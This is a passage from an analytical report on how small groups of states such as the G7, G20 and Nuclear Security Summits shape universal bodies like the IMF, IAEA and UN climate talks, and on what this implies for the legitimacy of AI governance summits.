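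Dellmuth and Tallberg later extended the comparison to regional bodies such as the African Union and the EU, and again found that information about both procedure and results changed people's views. More of the qualities mattered in the Philippines and the United States than in Germany and South Africa, which suggests that concern for procedure doesn't divide simply between people in poorer or rising countries and people in rich ones.

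Neither study included a body that governs AI, and it would be unwise to apply an estimate from another subject to AI because results differed so much between subjects. Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the IMF, while none had a detectable effect on confidence in the UN's climate work.

### More countries, or the right ones

Researchers have tested the effect of inclusiveness more directly for climate agreements, usually with conjoint experiments. Respondents choose between two invented agreements whose features vary at random, and researchers use the choices of thousands of people to estimate how much each feature matters.

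In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) gave four such choices each to 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 made people 9 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement, and raising it to 160 made them 15 points more likely. Doubling the cost to households, from 0.5% to 1% of GDP, made them 10 points less likely. Going from 20 to 80 countries therefore increased support, on average, about as much as halving the cost. The published version, *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, also reports higher support for agreements that include more countries.

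Respondents may have wanted more countries in the agreement for reasons unrelated to fair procedure, even though the result looks like strong support for inclusion. The experiment varied who had to act, not who had written the rules, and more countries cutting emissions means less warming and fewer free riders. Among people who favoured climate cooperation in general, going from 20 to 160 countries added 20 points, compared with 9 among those who didn't. The effect was also almost twice as large among people who, in a gift-card game, gave more when the other player did. Both patterns suggest respondents were thinking about whether the agreement would work and whether others would do their share.

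Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tried to isolate how effectiveness affects support for joint action. They asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. Approval was 53% when only the respondent's own country acted and 59% when "other major economies" did the same. Among respondents who also read that experts expected the policy to avoid most of the damage from climate change, approval was 57% for acting alone and 62% for acting jointly. Among those who read that it would avoid only a little, joint action made almost no difference to approval. This last result suggests that people like joint action because it works better, but that doesn't explain why joint action still added about 5 points when everyone had been told that the policy would work.

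The phrase "other major economies" describes a group like the G20, and it raised support by 6 points without any mention of the rest of the world. A forum of major economies might therefore get some of the public approval that multilateral action gets, even while leaving most countries out.

The closest test of the effect of having a say is in Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*. They gave five choices each to 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States, and varied how countries made decisions separately from how many took part. In both countries, support rose when more countries participated and when countries decided the details jointly. This suggests that people value shared rule-making for its own sake, or at least expect better rules from it. But China and the United States would be included in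 almost any negotiation, so their citizens' views on consulting others provide little evidence of how people react in a country that nobody consulted.

In *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC*, Gampfer (2016) ran conjoint experiments on nationally representative samples in the United States and India, and found that small-group approaches to climate tended to get low public support. Support rose when the club combined benefits reserved for its members with sanctions on countries outside. If that holds more widely, a government that wants its voters to back a club has a reason to make it harsher on outsiders, who are already the most likely to reject it.

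For trade, however, *Institutional Design, Information Transmission, and Public Opinion* reports two survey experiments in which Americans were more supportive of agreements negotiated with like-minded countries. Republicans strongly preferred the United States to have a veto, while Democrats preferred equal voting rules. Respondents' views depended largely on whether they thought the deal would benefit the nation, trusted the negotiators and considered the rules fair. Limited membership can therefore reassure insiders, at least when they expect the excluded countries to be bad partners. Voters' reactions to limited membership in an AI agreement could depend on whether they see the agreement as a joint effort against a common danger or as a way to share valuable technology with friendly countries.

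### Does distrust spread to the UN?

Even if exclusion reduces a small group's legitimacy, it might not harm the universal bodies. Distrust of the group could spread to them, but they could also look better by comparison because they are open.

Brandi quotes the South African campaigner Kumi Naidoo, who in 2009 described the G8 as "consistently undermining the work of other multilateral initiatives". Falkner (2015), by contrast, argues that climate clubs can help restore the legitimacy of the global climate regime, because shifts in power have slowed the wider negotiations. Neither statement reports a measured effect, since Naidoo was making a case as an activist and Falkner was setting out what clubs could do.

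The best evidence that openness helps the UN comes from a survey of people who attend its meetings. Matthias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi asked participants at the UN climate conferences in Warsaw and Lima which forums outside the UN process were important for tackling climate change. Of the 1,500 people given the survey, 922 responded, according to ScienceNordic. Respondents preferred state-led multilateral forums similar to the UN's own, and support for clubs was weak in all parts of the world, Linköping University reported. But people who travel to UN conferences are likely to believe in them already. The survey also can't show that clubs made the UN more popular, since it has no comparison with a world without clubs.

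Blom argues that legitimacy spreads between institutions, but the evidence is the reallocation of seats on financial bodies after 2008, not a change in opinion. In the control group of the survey by Dellmuth and colleagues, average confidence in the UN on security differed from confidence in the IMF by only about half a point on the 11-point scale. This is a small hint that people barely distinguish between international bodies, in which case distrust of one might well affect the others. But they might equally have judged the two separately and arrived at similar scores.

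Exclusion from a small group could make a universal body seem less legitimate or more so, depending on how closely the two appear to be linked. Dellmuth and colleagues cite work by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. By that logic, a UN body that simply endorsed a text written by the G7 would share the blame for it. A UN body that gave excluded countries another place to negotiate could seem more legitimate by comparison.

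A simple experiment would settle this. Researchers would tell half of a sample of people in an excluded country about a summit held without their government, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone how much confidence they have in the UN. None of the experiments described here did this, for AI or any other subject.

### From belief to compliance

The link from belief to behaviour has the least evidence. Dellmuth and colleagues start from the idea that an organisation with more popular legitimacy may find it easier to secure compliance, but their experiment measures only confidence. The climate experiments measure only support for hypothetical agreements.

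Schaffer and Umit's *Public support for national vs. international climate change obligations* is slightly more relevant. In a survey experiment in Switzerland, they described government policies to cut emissions as either a national or an international obligation. People who read the international description rated the emissions target only slightly more favourably. If an international commitment adds so little to public support for a policy, doubts about how governments made the commitment probably can't reduce that support much.

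It also matters whether one country's refusal would lead others to give up. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer gave some of their respondents information about other countries' coal use. When people learned that the United Kingdom was burning more coal, their chance of accepting the most popular climate agreement fell by 12 percentage points but stayed above 75%. Other countries' behaviour hardly affected Chinese respondents' preferences about the terms of an agreement. If AI is similar, a few resentful outsiders could break the rules without destroying public support for those rules elsewhere.

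Equal say raised confidence by 0.256 points, so for it to make compliance 10 percentage points more likely, each point of confidence would have to raise compliance by roughly 39 percentage points. That seems implausibly high for the general public, most of whom will never have heard of the rule. Even if the true effect of exclusion on confidence were four times as large, each point would still have to raise compliance by about 10 percentage points.

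But ministers and officials, not the public, decide whether to comply, and they know which meetings their country was left out of. Støre was a foreign minister, and resentment among a few people in such positions could change what a state does without showing up in any survey of voters. They also have more to lose than voters do from acting on that resentment. Viola describes how the IMF and other financial bodies publish assessments of countries' financial systems and leave investors to punish countries that look risky. These bodies can't enforce their standards, but a finance minister who thinks the standards are illegitimate still has to borrow, and so has a reason to comply.

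Resentment over exclusion should matter most where ignoring a rule carries no penalty. A government that disregards a declaration from an AI summit faces no obvious penalty comparable to a higher interest rate, so its opinion of how the declaration was made can have more influence on what it does. No study cited here has measured whether governments left out of AI summits follow the resulting commitments less than those that attended. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because hosts tend to invite countries that have AI companies to regulate and officials who can regulate them.

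## When small groups work through existing organisations: the IMF and the nuclear agency

A summit has no staff to lend money or advise governments on guarding uranium, so when a small-group forum wants something done in many countries, it usually asks an organisation that already does that kind of work. The forum delegates by giving the organisation a task, money or political backing. The organisation can end up with more money and more work while a few of its members decide what it does.

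*Concert Governance* (Hagebölling, 2021), an Oxford thesis on how the G7 and G20 direct other institutions, describes this as "orchestration" rather than delegation. An organisation answers to its own members, and an informal group has no legal power to give it authority or take it away. The group instead steers by issuing joint calls, bringing organisations together, endorsing their work and helping to pay for it.

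The thesis also describes a trade-off between controlling an organisation and benefiting from it. A group may want an organisation's expertise, capacity, credibility or legitimacy. Close control does little harm to expertise or capacity, since closely supervised experts still know their subject. It does more harm to credibility and legitimacy, because few people will trust an organisation that takes orders from one group.

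The IMF, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has dealt with small groups of its members for over sixty years. Nearly every country belongs to it, but some have more votes than others. Each member has a quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy and determines how much it pays in and how many votes it has.

### The Group of Ten and the Committee of Twenty

In 1961 ten large industrial countries formed the Group of Ten to fund a credit line for the IMF, according to *Policy Cooperation*, a chapter of the IMF's official history. The arrangement gave the IMF extra money for emergencies and the ten countries a reason to meet on their own.

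By 1966 the ten were discussing how to create new international reserves. They proposed joint meetings between their deputies and the IMF's Executive Directors, who run the organisation day to day on behalf of all its members. According to Abrams's *The IMF Council of Governors*, a study based on the IMF's internal records, several other countries objected because they expected to be subordinate in the talks. The meetings went ahead anyway, but the Egyptian director stayed away.

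The quarrel grew after August 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold and the system of fixed exchange rates broke down. In November, developing countries formed the Group of Twenty-Four (G-24) as a counterweight to the Group of Ten. The Group of Ten agreed on new exchange rates in December at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. In 1972, India's governor at the IMF complained that members were using the IMF for "ratifying what has already been settled among a few important members".

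Some rich countries outside the largest few shared the complaint. The director for the Nordic countries said that the IMF was losing authority because its Executive Board lacked political weight, so governments took issues elsewhere. By this account, the small groups existed partly because the board was weak. To remedy this, the IMF's governors created the Committee of Twenty in July 1972. It was a committee of ministers inside the IMF, with one seat for each of the 20 constituencies that elected or appointed an Executive Director. Nobody voted against it, and only Algeria abstained.

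Exclusion had therefore led to a more representative body within the organisation. But eight months later, on 25 March 1973, just before the committee's second meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, invited the finance ministers of West Germany, France and the United Kingdom to the White House library. Japan joined them in September to form the Group of Five, which met in secret and was half the size of the group that had caused the original complaint.

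The Committee of Twenty met six times without agreeing on a new monetary system. Eichengreen (2023) attributes the failure to differing national interests, disagreement about what the problem was, the linking of monetary reform to development finance, and reluctance to give the IMF more authority. All of these obstacles could have existed without the Group of Five, so the case for blaming the group is weak. Its members may still have had less reason to compromise in the committee once they could meet elsewhere.

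In 1974 the governors replaced the committee with an Interim Committee of similar composition, which became the permanent International Monetary and Financial Committee in 1999. This committee only gives advice. Since 1978 the IMF's articles have also allowed a council of ministers with power to make decisions, but creating it needs 85% of the votes, and members have never done so. Not all the excluded countries wanted the council. In 1980 the directors for Brazil, Indonesia and Uganda opposed setting it up at that time, as did those for West Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Some directors feared that a council would take authority from the Executive Board, where developing countries already had seats.

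### From Rambouillet to Jamaica

By August 1975 the Interim Committee had mostly agreed on larger quotas and on what to do with the IMF's gold. According to *The Proposed IMF Agreement on Gold*, a 1975 report, the remaining obstacle was whether members could choose freely between fixed and floating exchange rates. France wanted stable rates, while the United States wanted freedom to float.

That autumn the American official Edwin Yeo and his French counterpart, Jacques de Larosière, worked out a compromise. Members would aim for a "stable system of exchange rates". The French could read this as a promise of stability, and the Americans as a promise about the system and not the rates. The leaders of six countries endorsed it at the first of what became the G7 summits, held at Rambouillet, near Paris, in November. In the *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975), they said that France and the United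 States had reached their understanding "at the request of many other countries" and that it would help the IMF's Interim Committee to agree in Jamaica.

The committee met in Kingston on 7 and 8 January 1976 and accepted the compromise. The British Chancellor, Denis Healey, told Parliament that the two countries had found a basis "acceptable to all other countries", according to Hansard (1976), the official record of its debates. Healey had a motive for saying so, since Britain had attended the Rambouillet summit.

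The day before the Kingston meeting, ministers from developing countries had complained that "restricted groups of countries" were still taking decisions that affected everyone. But the G-24's *Twelfth Meeting of Ministers Communiqué* (1976) is mostly about money, and the ministers got part of the financial help they asked for. They had asked for a trust fund for poor countries, and the committee agreed to set one up from the profits on 25 million ounces of IMF gold. They had also asked for a permanent increase in how much they could borrow, but got a 45% increase that would lapse once the new quotas came into force. Healey estimated that the new measures would make more than $5 billion available to developing countries over the next year or so.

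The United States kept a more durable advantage, the power to block important decisions. Quotas were to rise by a third overall, but the American one by only about a quarter, from roughly $8 billion to $10 billion, so the American share of the total would shrink. In *Memorandum From Secretary of the Treasury Simon to President Ford*, Simon assured the president that the country could still block such decisions, because members had also agreed to change many of the required majorities. A return to fixed rates, for instance, would need 85% of the votes, so any country with more than 15% could prevent it.

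The IMF's governors approved the amendment on 30 April 1976 and sent it to all 128 members for acceptance, according to Edwards's *The Currency Exchange Rate Provisions of the Proposed Amended Articles of Agreement*. The amendment came into force in April 1978, 29 months after Rambouillet.

The IMF gave up its power to object when a member changed its exchange rate. It had already lost that power in practice, because the major currencies had been floating since 1973 in breach of the IMF's articles. The amendment gave it rules that members could obey and a new duty to monitor their exchange-rate policies. This was probably a good trade for the IMF, and the Committee of Twenty had failed to produce it. However, the committee had been attempting a much more comprehensive reform, as Healey acknowledged, so its failure doesn't show that two countries are better than twenty at solving the same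 problem.

The large countries soon did much of the monitoring themselves. In 1982 the Group of Five invited the IMF's managing director to join its discussions of economic policy. The group had no secretariat, France and the United States were at odds again, and the managing director could supply data, a neutral voice and the perspective of other countries. But the IMF's historian judges that the organisation's role was "significant, if secondary" and that it took part only as long as the countries' officials wanted it there. The managing director represented the excluded countries in these discussions, but they had not sent him and the group could stop inviting him.

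### The money and the votes after 2009

When the leaders of the G20 met in London on 2 April 2009, during the global financial crisis, they announced a $1.1 trillion programme in the G20's *Global Plan for Recovery and Reform* (2009). It had four main parts:

- $500 billion in new resources for the IMF, trebling them to $750 billion
- a $250 billion issue of special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the IMF creates and distributes to members in proportion to their quotas
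- at least $100 billion in additional lending by development banks
- $250 billion to support trade finance

The SDRs came quickest, in August 2009. About $100 billion went to emerging and developing countries, most of which had not been at the London summit. But the IMF distributes SDRs by quota, so the largest amounts went to the rich countries that needed them least.

The money for lending took longer. Governments first promised the IMF $250 billion in loans, then made these part of a larger credit line called the New Arrangements to Borrow. In April 2010 the IMF (2010) approved a tenfold expansion of this line, to about $550 billion, with 26 existing lenders and 13 prospective ones. The expansion took effect on 11 March 2011, nearly two years after the London summit, though the IMF could draw on the earlier bilateral loans in the meantime.

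The G20's decision made the IMF much more effective. The IMF had been lending almost nothing on ordinary terms before the crisis, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2014), and it then increased that lending enormously. The countries that borrowed were mostly outside the G20, so they benefited from a decision they had no part in. The UN held its own conference on the crisis that June but had no comparable money to offer.

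Borrowing also had a political advantage for the countries that dominated the IMF. Loans, unlike quota increases, don't change any country's votes, as Chowla (2009) pointed out in *IMF*, an article for the campaign group Bretton Woods Project. The G20 had tripled the organisation's resources without changing its distribution of power.

The leaders addressed that at later summits. In Pittsburgh in September 2009 they promised to move at least 5% of quota shares to fast-growing emerging and developing countries, and their finance ministers raised the figure to more than 6% in October 2010. The IMF's governors approved the package that December with 95.32% of the votes, above the 85% required. It doubled total quotas and put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten largest members. According to India Writes' *India gets more voting rights in IMF*, China's voting share rose from 3.8% to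 6% and India's from 2.3% to 2.6%. China produced about 15% of the world's output by then, so its new share was still far below its economic weight.

The IMF (2010) set a target of October 2012 for members to ratify the package. It took effect on 26 January 2016, more than three years late. The United States caused the delay. It had agreed to the reform, but Congress did not authorise it until December 2015. The accompanying amendment needed the acceptance of members with 85% of the votes, and the United States held more than 16%, so all the other members together would have fallen just short.

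| Small-group agreement | Date agreed | In effect at the IMF | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange-rate compromise (Rambouillet) | November 1975 | April 1978 | 29 months |
| $250 billion SDR issue (London) | April 2009 | August 2009 | 4 months |
| Expanded credit line (London) | April 2009 | March 2011 | 23 months |
| Shift in quota shares (Pittsburgh) | September 2009 | January 2016 | 76 months |

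All four agreements came from small groups, so the number of negotiators can't explain why one took 4 months and another 76. The SDR allocation needed only a vote of the IMF's governors, while the quota reform needed national ratification, which in many countries meant parliamentary approval. The reform also took votes away from some of the countries that had to approve it, though not enough from the United States to end its veto. A small group reaches a deal faster, but it saves little or no time afterwards, when legislatures that were not at the summit have to act.

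The same thing is happening again. In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in quotas, this time without redistributing votes. Three years later the US administration was still seeking approval from Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). Brazil wants the next review to redistribute voting shares. According to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), the more powerful members don't want to reduce theirs, and Japan still has a slightly larger share than China.

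The G20 gave seats to Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa, which also take part in the G-24's work. *A Brief History of the G-24* (Boughton, 2018) notes that the small and poor countries remained outside the G20 and still relied on the G-24 to speak for them. Admitting a small group's strongest critics makes the group more representative, but it can also weaken the countries that remain outside, because their most influential allies now have a stake in the group.

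### The Financial Stability Board's regional groups

In London, the G20 also acted outside the IMF by turning the Financial Stability Forum, where the G7 had held most of the national seats, into the Financial Stability Board. Most countries still had no seat on the board, although their banks would have to deal with the rules it produced.

In 2011 the board set up six regional consultative groups, covering the Americas, Asia, Europe, the former Soviet states, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Each has one chair from a member country and one from a non-member. Through these groups, around 70 jurisdictions outside the board hear about its work and can comment on it, but the board's members make the decisions.

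There is some evidence that the board listened to non-members. It gathered their views, along with those of members, for a 2012 report on whether the new financial rules had harmful side effects in emerging and developing economies. This shows consultation, but not influence. Evidence of influence would be a proposed standard that the board changed after non-members objected, preferably one on which no member had raised the same objection, since Kenya or Peru might get what it asked for because India or Brazil, which are members, had asked for it too. Attendance lists and meeting summaries can't settle this, and the board leaves no voting record because it decides by consensus.

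The groups therefore seem better at spreading rules than at writing them. This has some value for a regulator with a small staff, who learns early what foreign banks and investors will expect, but it doesn't answer the objection that other people chose the rules.

Cédric Dupont argues in Global Challenges' *What Future Role for the Gs in the Multilateral System?* (2020) that neither the upgraded G20 nor the board remedied the fragmentation of global financial governance.

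### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2010 President Obama hosted a summit in Washington of 47 countries, including the United States, on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Three more summits followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, each with just over 50 countries. The hosts wanted countries with nuclear material or nuclear programmes, and some regional balance. They invited India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not Iran or North Korea.

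The universal body in this field is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. It had about 150 members in 2010, roughly a hundred of which had no seat at the Washington summit. The agency inspects nuclear material to check that governments aren't diverting it to weapons, but it has no comparable right to inspect the locks and guards that protect it. It writes security guidance, trains people and sends advisers to countries that ask for them, and it has relied heavily on voluntary contributions to fund this work.

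The nuclear security summits gave the IAEA political backing and some money. In the first communiqué, the leaders affirmed its essential role and promised to ensure it had the resources it needed, and several governments pledged contributions to its Nuclear Security Fund. At The Hague, 35 countries promised to build its guidance into their national rules. The IAEA later circulated that promise as a document that any member could join, and China and India, which had attended the summit without signing, did so. This is close to the sequence that defenders of small groups describe.

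The summits also gave governments a deadline, because leaders had a reason to finish work before meeting the American president. Chile sent away the last of its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, a few weeks before the first summit, and Ukraine did so just before the second. But both removals were part of programmes that began before the summits, so the meetings may have affected when the uranium left more than whether it left.

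The summits' contribution to the main legal change is even harder to judge. In 2005 the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material agreed to extend it to material used, stored and moved within a country. Two-thirds of them had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect. Summit leaders repeatedly urged countries to ratify, and the amendment came into force in May 2016, a month after the last summit and nearly eleven years after it was agreed. The United States, which had started the summits, ratified only in 2015.

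Russia attended the first three summits. In late 2014 it said it would not help prepare the fourth, held in 2016, and it did not attend. Its foreign ministry objected that the organisers had given past hosts special privileges. It also objected to their plan to draw up guidelines for the IAEA, the UN and other organisations, which it said would impose the opinion of a limited group of states on bodies with many more members. One would expect this second objection from an excluded state, but Russia raised it despite having been invited.

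The timing suggests Russia had another motive. The G8 had suspended Russia in March 2014, and that December Russia also ended most of its joint work with the United States on securing nuclear material inside Russia. That work was bilateral, so concern for other IAEA members' rights can't explain why Russia ended it. Russia's objection to the summit may also have been sincere, but Russia would probably have pulled back without it.

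Whatever Russia's motive, its absence mattered because Russia and the United States have most of the world's nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material. A summit on securing that material lacked one of the two countries it most needed, even though 52 others attended.

The leaders who did come to Washington in 2016 adopted five action plans:

- one for the IAEA
- one for the UN
- one for INTERPOL, the international police organisation
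- one for the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership that Russia and the United States had founded
- one for the Global Partnership, a G7-led programme that pays for work against weapons of mass destruction

The plans listed what the participating governments would support in each body. The governments couldn't use them to instruct the organisations, which is the legal limit Hagebölling describes.

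The leaders stopped meeting after 2016, but officials carried on. About 40 countries formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, which meets alongside the IAEA's annual General Conference and accepts new members. The IAEA held a ministerial conference on nuclear security, open to all its members, in 2013 and others in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The amended convention and the promise first made at The Hague remain in force. The work therefore ended up in the universal body, but without the presidents and prime ministers whose attendance had determined how fast it moved.

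### Where steering becomes control

Hagebölling is right about the law in all these cases, since none of the small groups could amend the IMF's articles, spend its money or give the IAEA an order. But this legal limit matters much more in practice at the IAEA than at the IMF.

The IMF's governors are usually finance ministers or central bank governors, and those from G20 countries also attend the G20's finance meetings. They can settle a question there and then vote on it at the IMF, where their countries hold most of the votes. Other members can still speak during the formal procedure, but they have little chance of winning the vote. At the IAEA's General Conference, by contrast, each country has one vote. The countries at the nuclear summits made up only about a third of the agency's members, so they needed others to agree or at least not object.

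The UN General Assembly is more like the IAEA than the IMF in this respect. The G7 countries have seven of its 193 votes, and would need to persuade many other countries before a UN body on AI took up their plans. They would have more control over an organisation that weighted votes by money or computing power, but such an organisation would find it harder to claim to represent everyone.

The thesis also predicts that groups will spread work among several organisations, using each for what it does best. Both the London summit and the 2016 action plans fit this prediction. The summit relied on the IMF for lending and the Financial Stability Board for coordinating rules, while the action plans relied on INTERPOL for police work and the IAEA for technical guidance. But these organisations already had those jobs, so the work would have been divided the same way even if nobody had thought about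 control. The cases therefore provide little support for the idea that leaders were managing a trade-off.

The claim that control reduces an organisation's credibility has better support. National authorities thought that the IMF had worked effectively with the G20 and other bodies during the crisis, but many worried about "a possible erosion of the IMF's independence, whether actual or perceived", according to the Evaluation Cooperation Group's summary of the 2014 evaluation. Hagebölling would expect this pattern, with capacity increased and credibility in doubt. However, the evidence is concern that officials expressed to evaluators, not a measured loss of credibility. In a 2018 update, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the voice of emerging and developing countries had increased meaningfully, though accountability and representation remained concerns. The G20 had pushed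 for the reforms that increased these countries' voice.

The IMF's independence can also suffer when no small group is involved. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reported in October 2026 that the fund had reduced its work on climate and gender under pressure from the US administration, and that member countries felt pressure to avoid discussing climate. The United States exerted this pressure through its 16% of the votes, its veto and its money, all of which it would have had even if the G20 had never met at leaders' level.

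## When a small group's deal needs everyone's consent: climate, trade and copyright

The G20 could turn its promises into IMF decisions because its members hold most of the IMF's votes. No group has that advantage in the UN climate talks. The parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty behind the talks, have never agreed on a voting rule. Since 1996 they have applied draft rules of procedure without the rule on voting, so they decide by consensus (Rajamani 2010). This usually means a text passes if no country formally objects.

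### Copenhagen, December 2009

In December 2009, 194 parties met in Copenhagen to decide what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first emission targets, which were due to expire in 2012. Working groups open to every country had spent years drafting texts. The group negotiating long-term action handed over its drafts unfinished on 16 December, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its fifteenth session* (2010).

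The next day, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister and chair of the conference, gathered a smaller group of leaders. Denmark did not release the list of participants. Khor, whose *Copenhagen climate summit ends in discord* is critical of the hosts, counts 26 countries, while Rajamani lists 27 and the EU. The group included the largest emitters and countries that spoke for others: Grenada for the small island states, Lesotho for the least developed countries, Ethiopia for the African Group and Sudan for the main bloc of developing countries.

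The group did not include Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua or Ecuador, members of the left-wing alliance ALBA. Rajamani presumes that Denmark left them out because they opposed so much, including carbon markets, that their presence might have prevented any deal. Rajamani calls their exclusion a "calculated but misjudged risk".

The leaders' aides worked through Thursday night and settled only two and a half of twelve paragraphs, according to Dialogue Earth. On Friday President Obama walked in on a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The five leaders worked out the disputed wording, particularly on how other countries could check developing countries' emission cuts. An official who took part in the larger group told Khor that some of its leaders never saw the final draft.

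The result was the Copenhagen Accord. *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky, 2010) reports that countries recognised the need to limit warming to 2°C, and that each would choose its own target or actions and submit them for publication. Rich countries promised close to $30 billion for 2010–2012 and set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020.

Rasmussen presented the Accord at 3 a.m. on 19 December to delegates who had waited five hours for it. Some had already seen Obama announce a deal on television. Rasmussen gave them an hour to read it and tried to leave the podium, but Venezuela's delegate, Claudia Salerno, banged a nameplate on the table until he stopped.

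Several countries objected to the procedure. Bolivia argued that countries nobody had consulted could not count as represented, and Nicaragua said it respected only agreements made in an open process. Bodansky reports that the leading objectors called the small group's negotiation a "coup d'état" against the UN. Others also objected to the content. Cuba called the 2°C goal unacceptable, and Sudan argued that average warming of 2°C would mean far more than that in Africa. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, complained about the procedure and also said the money on offer could not buy its future.

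Exclusion from the drafting group doesn't explain very well who objected. Sudan was in the group and still led the opposition. Saudi Arabia was also in the group, and Bodansky noted in an email to colleagues that the Saudis accepted the Accord but opposed making it a conference decision. The Philippines, which was not in the group, supported adoption. So did Grenada and Ethiopia, speaking for dozens of small island and African states, most of which had not been in the group.

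The ALBA countries might have objected even if Denmark had invited them. They could have blocked the text on Friday afternoon instead of Saturday morning, or demanded changes that the United States or China would have refused. But leaving them out gave them a complaint that countries that had no objection to the content could share. The official report records that "many" parties had concerns about the process, but only "a number" formally objected to the Accord.

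Rasmussen said only four countries opposed the text. The United Kingdom and Slovenia suggested voting on it, or adopting it with the dissenters named in a footnote, but other countries replied that the rules allowed neither. After hours of informal talks, the conference agreed to "take note" of the Accord.

The UN General Assembly had defined this phrase in 2001 as meaning neither approval nor disapproval, according to the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. Inside Climate News' *Nearly 100 Countries Formally ‘Associate’ with Copenhagen Accord* quotes a statement by the climate secretariat that the Accord's provisions had no legal standing in the UN process, even for countries that later associated themselves with it, because the conference had neither adopted nor endorsed it. Any country could be listed at the top of the document, but only if it confirmed this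 in writing.

### From a list of names to the Cancún decisions

By 10 February 2010, countries producing more than 80% of the world's emissions had sent in their plans or asked to associate themselves with the Accord. The conference report the following month listed 114 parties, and the total eventually reached 141, according to the UNFCCC's *Information provided by Parties to the Convention relating to the Copenhagen Accord*. Those 141 were nearly three-quarters of all parties, most of which had not helped to write the Accord. The list includes Costa Rica, which had argued against adoption, but not Grenada, Saudi Arabia or Sudan, which were in the drafting group.

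The listed countries did not all support the Accord to the same degree. China, India and Brazil asked to be listed but avoided saying that they "associated" themselves with the Accord, because they didn't want it to start a process that could overtake the UN talks. Poorer countries also had funding to consider. Rajamani cites a European Commission official who suggested that countries might not qualify for the new funds unless they fully supported the Accord, though the United Kingdom did not intend to apply such a condition. Some of the 141 may therefore have been reluctant joiners of the kind Gruber describes.

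In December 2010, at the next conference, in Cancún, the parties adopted most of what they had only noted a year earlier. C2ES's *COP 16 Cancun*, a summary by an American climate policy centre, makes it possible to compare the two texts:

| Subject | Copenhagen Accord (2009) | Cancún decisions (2010) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature goal | 2°C, with 1.5°C to be considered by 2015 | The same, with a review in 2013–2015 |
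| National pledges | Each country chooses and lists its own | The conference takes note of the pledges already made |
| Money | Close to $30 billion for 2010–2012; $100 billion a year by 2020 | The same sums |
| Green Climate Fund | Proposed, without a governing board | A 24-member board, half from developing countries |
| Checks on developing countries' own actions | "International consultations and analysis" that respect sovereignty | The same, but "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and with no judgement of domestic policies |

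The countries outside the drafting group got little change to the goal, the pledges or the amounts of funding. They had more influence over the institutions, because the wider conference decided who would run the fund and how intrusive the checks could be.

Mexico, the host, had promised an open process, and the World Resources Institute's *Reflections on the Cancun Agreements* (2010) reports that most countries did not fear a "secret text" this time. *Third World Resurgence*, the magazine that published Khor's account of Copenhagen, describes invitation-only sessions at Cancún too. Unlike the Copenhagen hosts, Mexico also held regular open sessions to tell everyone else how the talks were going. Pairs of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, led the work on the main issues.

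Other things had changed besides openness. Delegates had known the main terms for a year, and C2ES reports that they feared a second failure could cripple the UN talks. Only Bolivia still objected. The UNFCCC record shows that it opposed the text, asked the chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, to respect the UN's rules on consensus, and repeated its objection before she declared the decision adopted. Espinosa overruled Bolivia on the grounds that one country could not prevent a consensus. To do the same in Copenhagen, Rasmussen would have had to overrule at least four countries.

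The way a few leaders drafted the Accord damaged the UN talks in the short run. It prevented a formal decision at the conference, delayed the fund by a year and left many delegates furious. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November*, a record of the Cancún talks, says that the outcome there "restored confidence in the UNFCCC process", which suggests that Copenhagen had reduced confidence only temporarily.

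In the long run, the Accord probably made the UN body more effective. C2ES notes that Cancún was the first time all major economies had pledged explicit actions under the convention. The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the basic design, in which countries set their own targets. Bolivia's preferred alternative was a second round of binding Kyoto targets, and its delegate said that the Accord's pledges would cut emissions by only 13 to 17% from 1990 levels, according to the Third World Network. But Japan refused to take on another Kyoto target and the United States had never joined the protocol, so a strong binding treaty was not available in 2010.

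Bodansky made a similar point in October 2010, in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The International Climate Change Regime*. He blamed the Accord's weakness mainly on the disagreement between the United States and China, and thought that better chairing would have produced much the same result. His argument is persuasive about what the Accord contained, but less persuasive about why the conference failed to adopt it. Small groups had written the final compromises at earlier climate conferences, going back to the convention's adoption in 1992, and the other countries had accepted them. Bodansky also expected no better result from Cancún, which proved too pessimistic.

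### Green rooms and the collapse at Seattle

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) allow voting, but in practice its members decide by consensus. To reach it, the director-general or a conference chair calls meetings of perhaps 20 to 40 delegations, known as "green room" meetings after a conference room at the WTO's Geneva headquarters. The large traders nearly always attend. For a long time, many smaller members learned about the meetings only afterwards, if at all.

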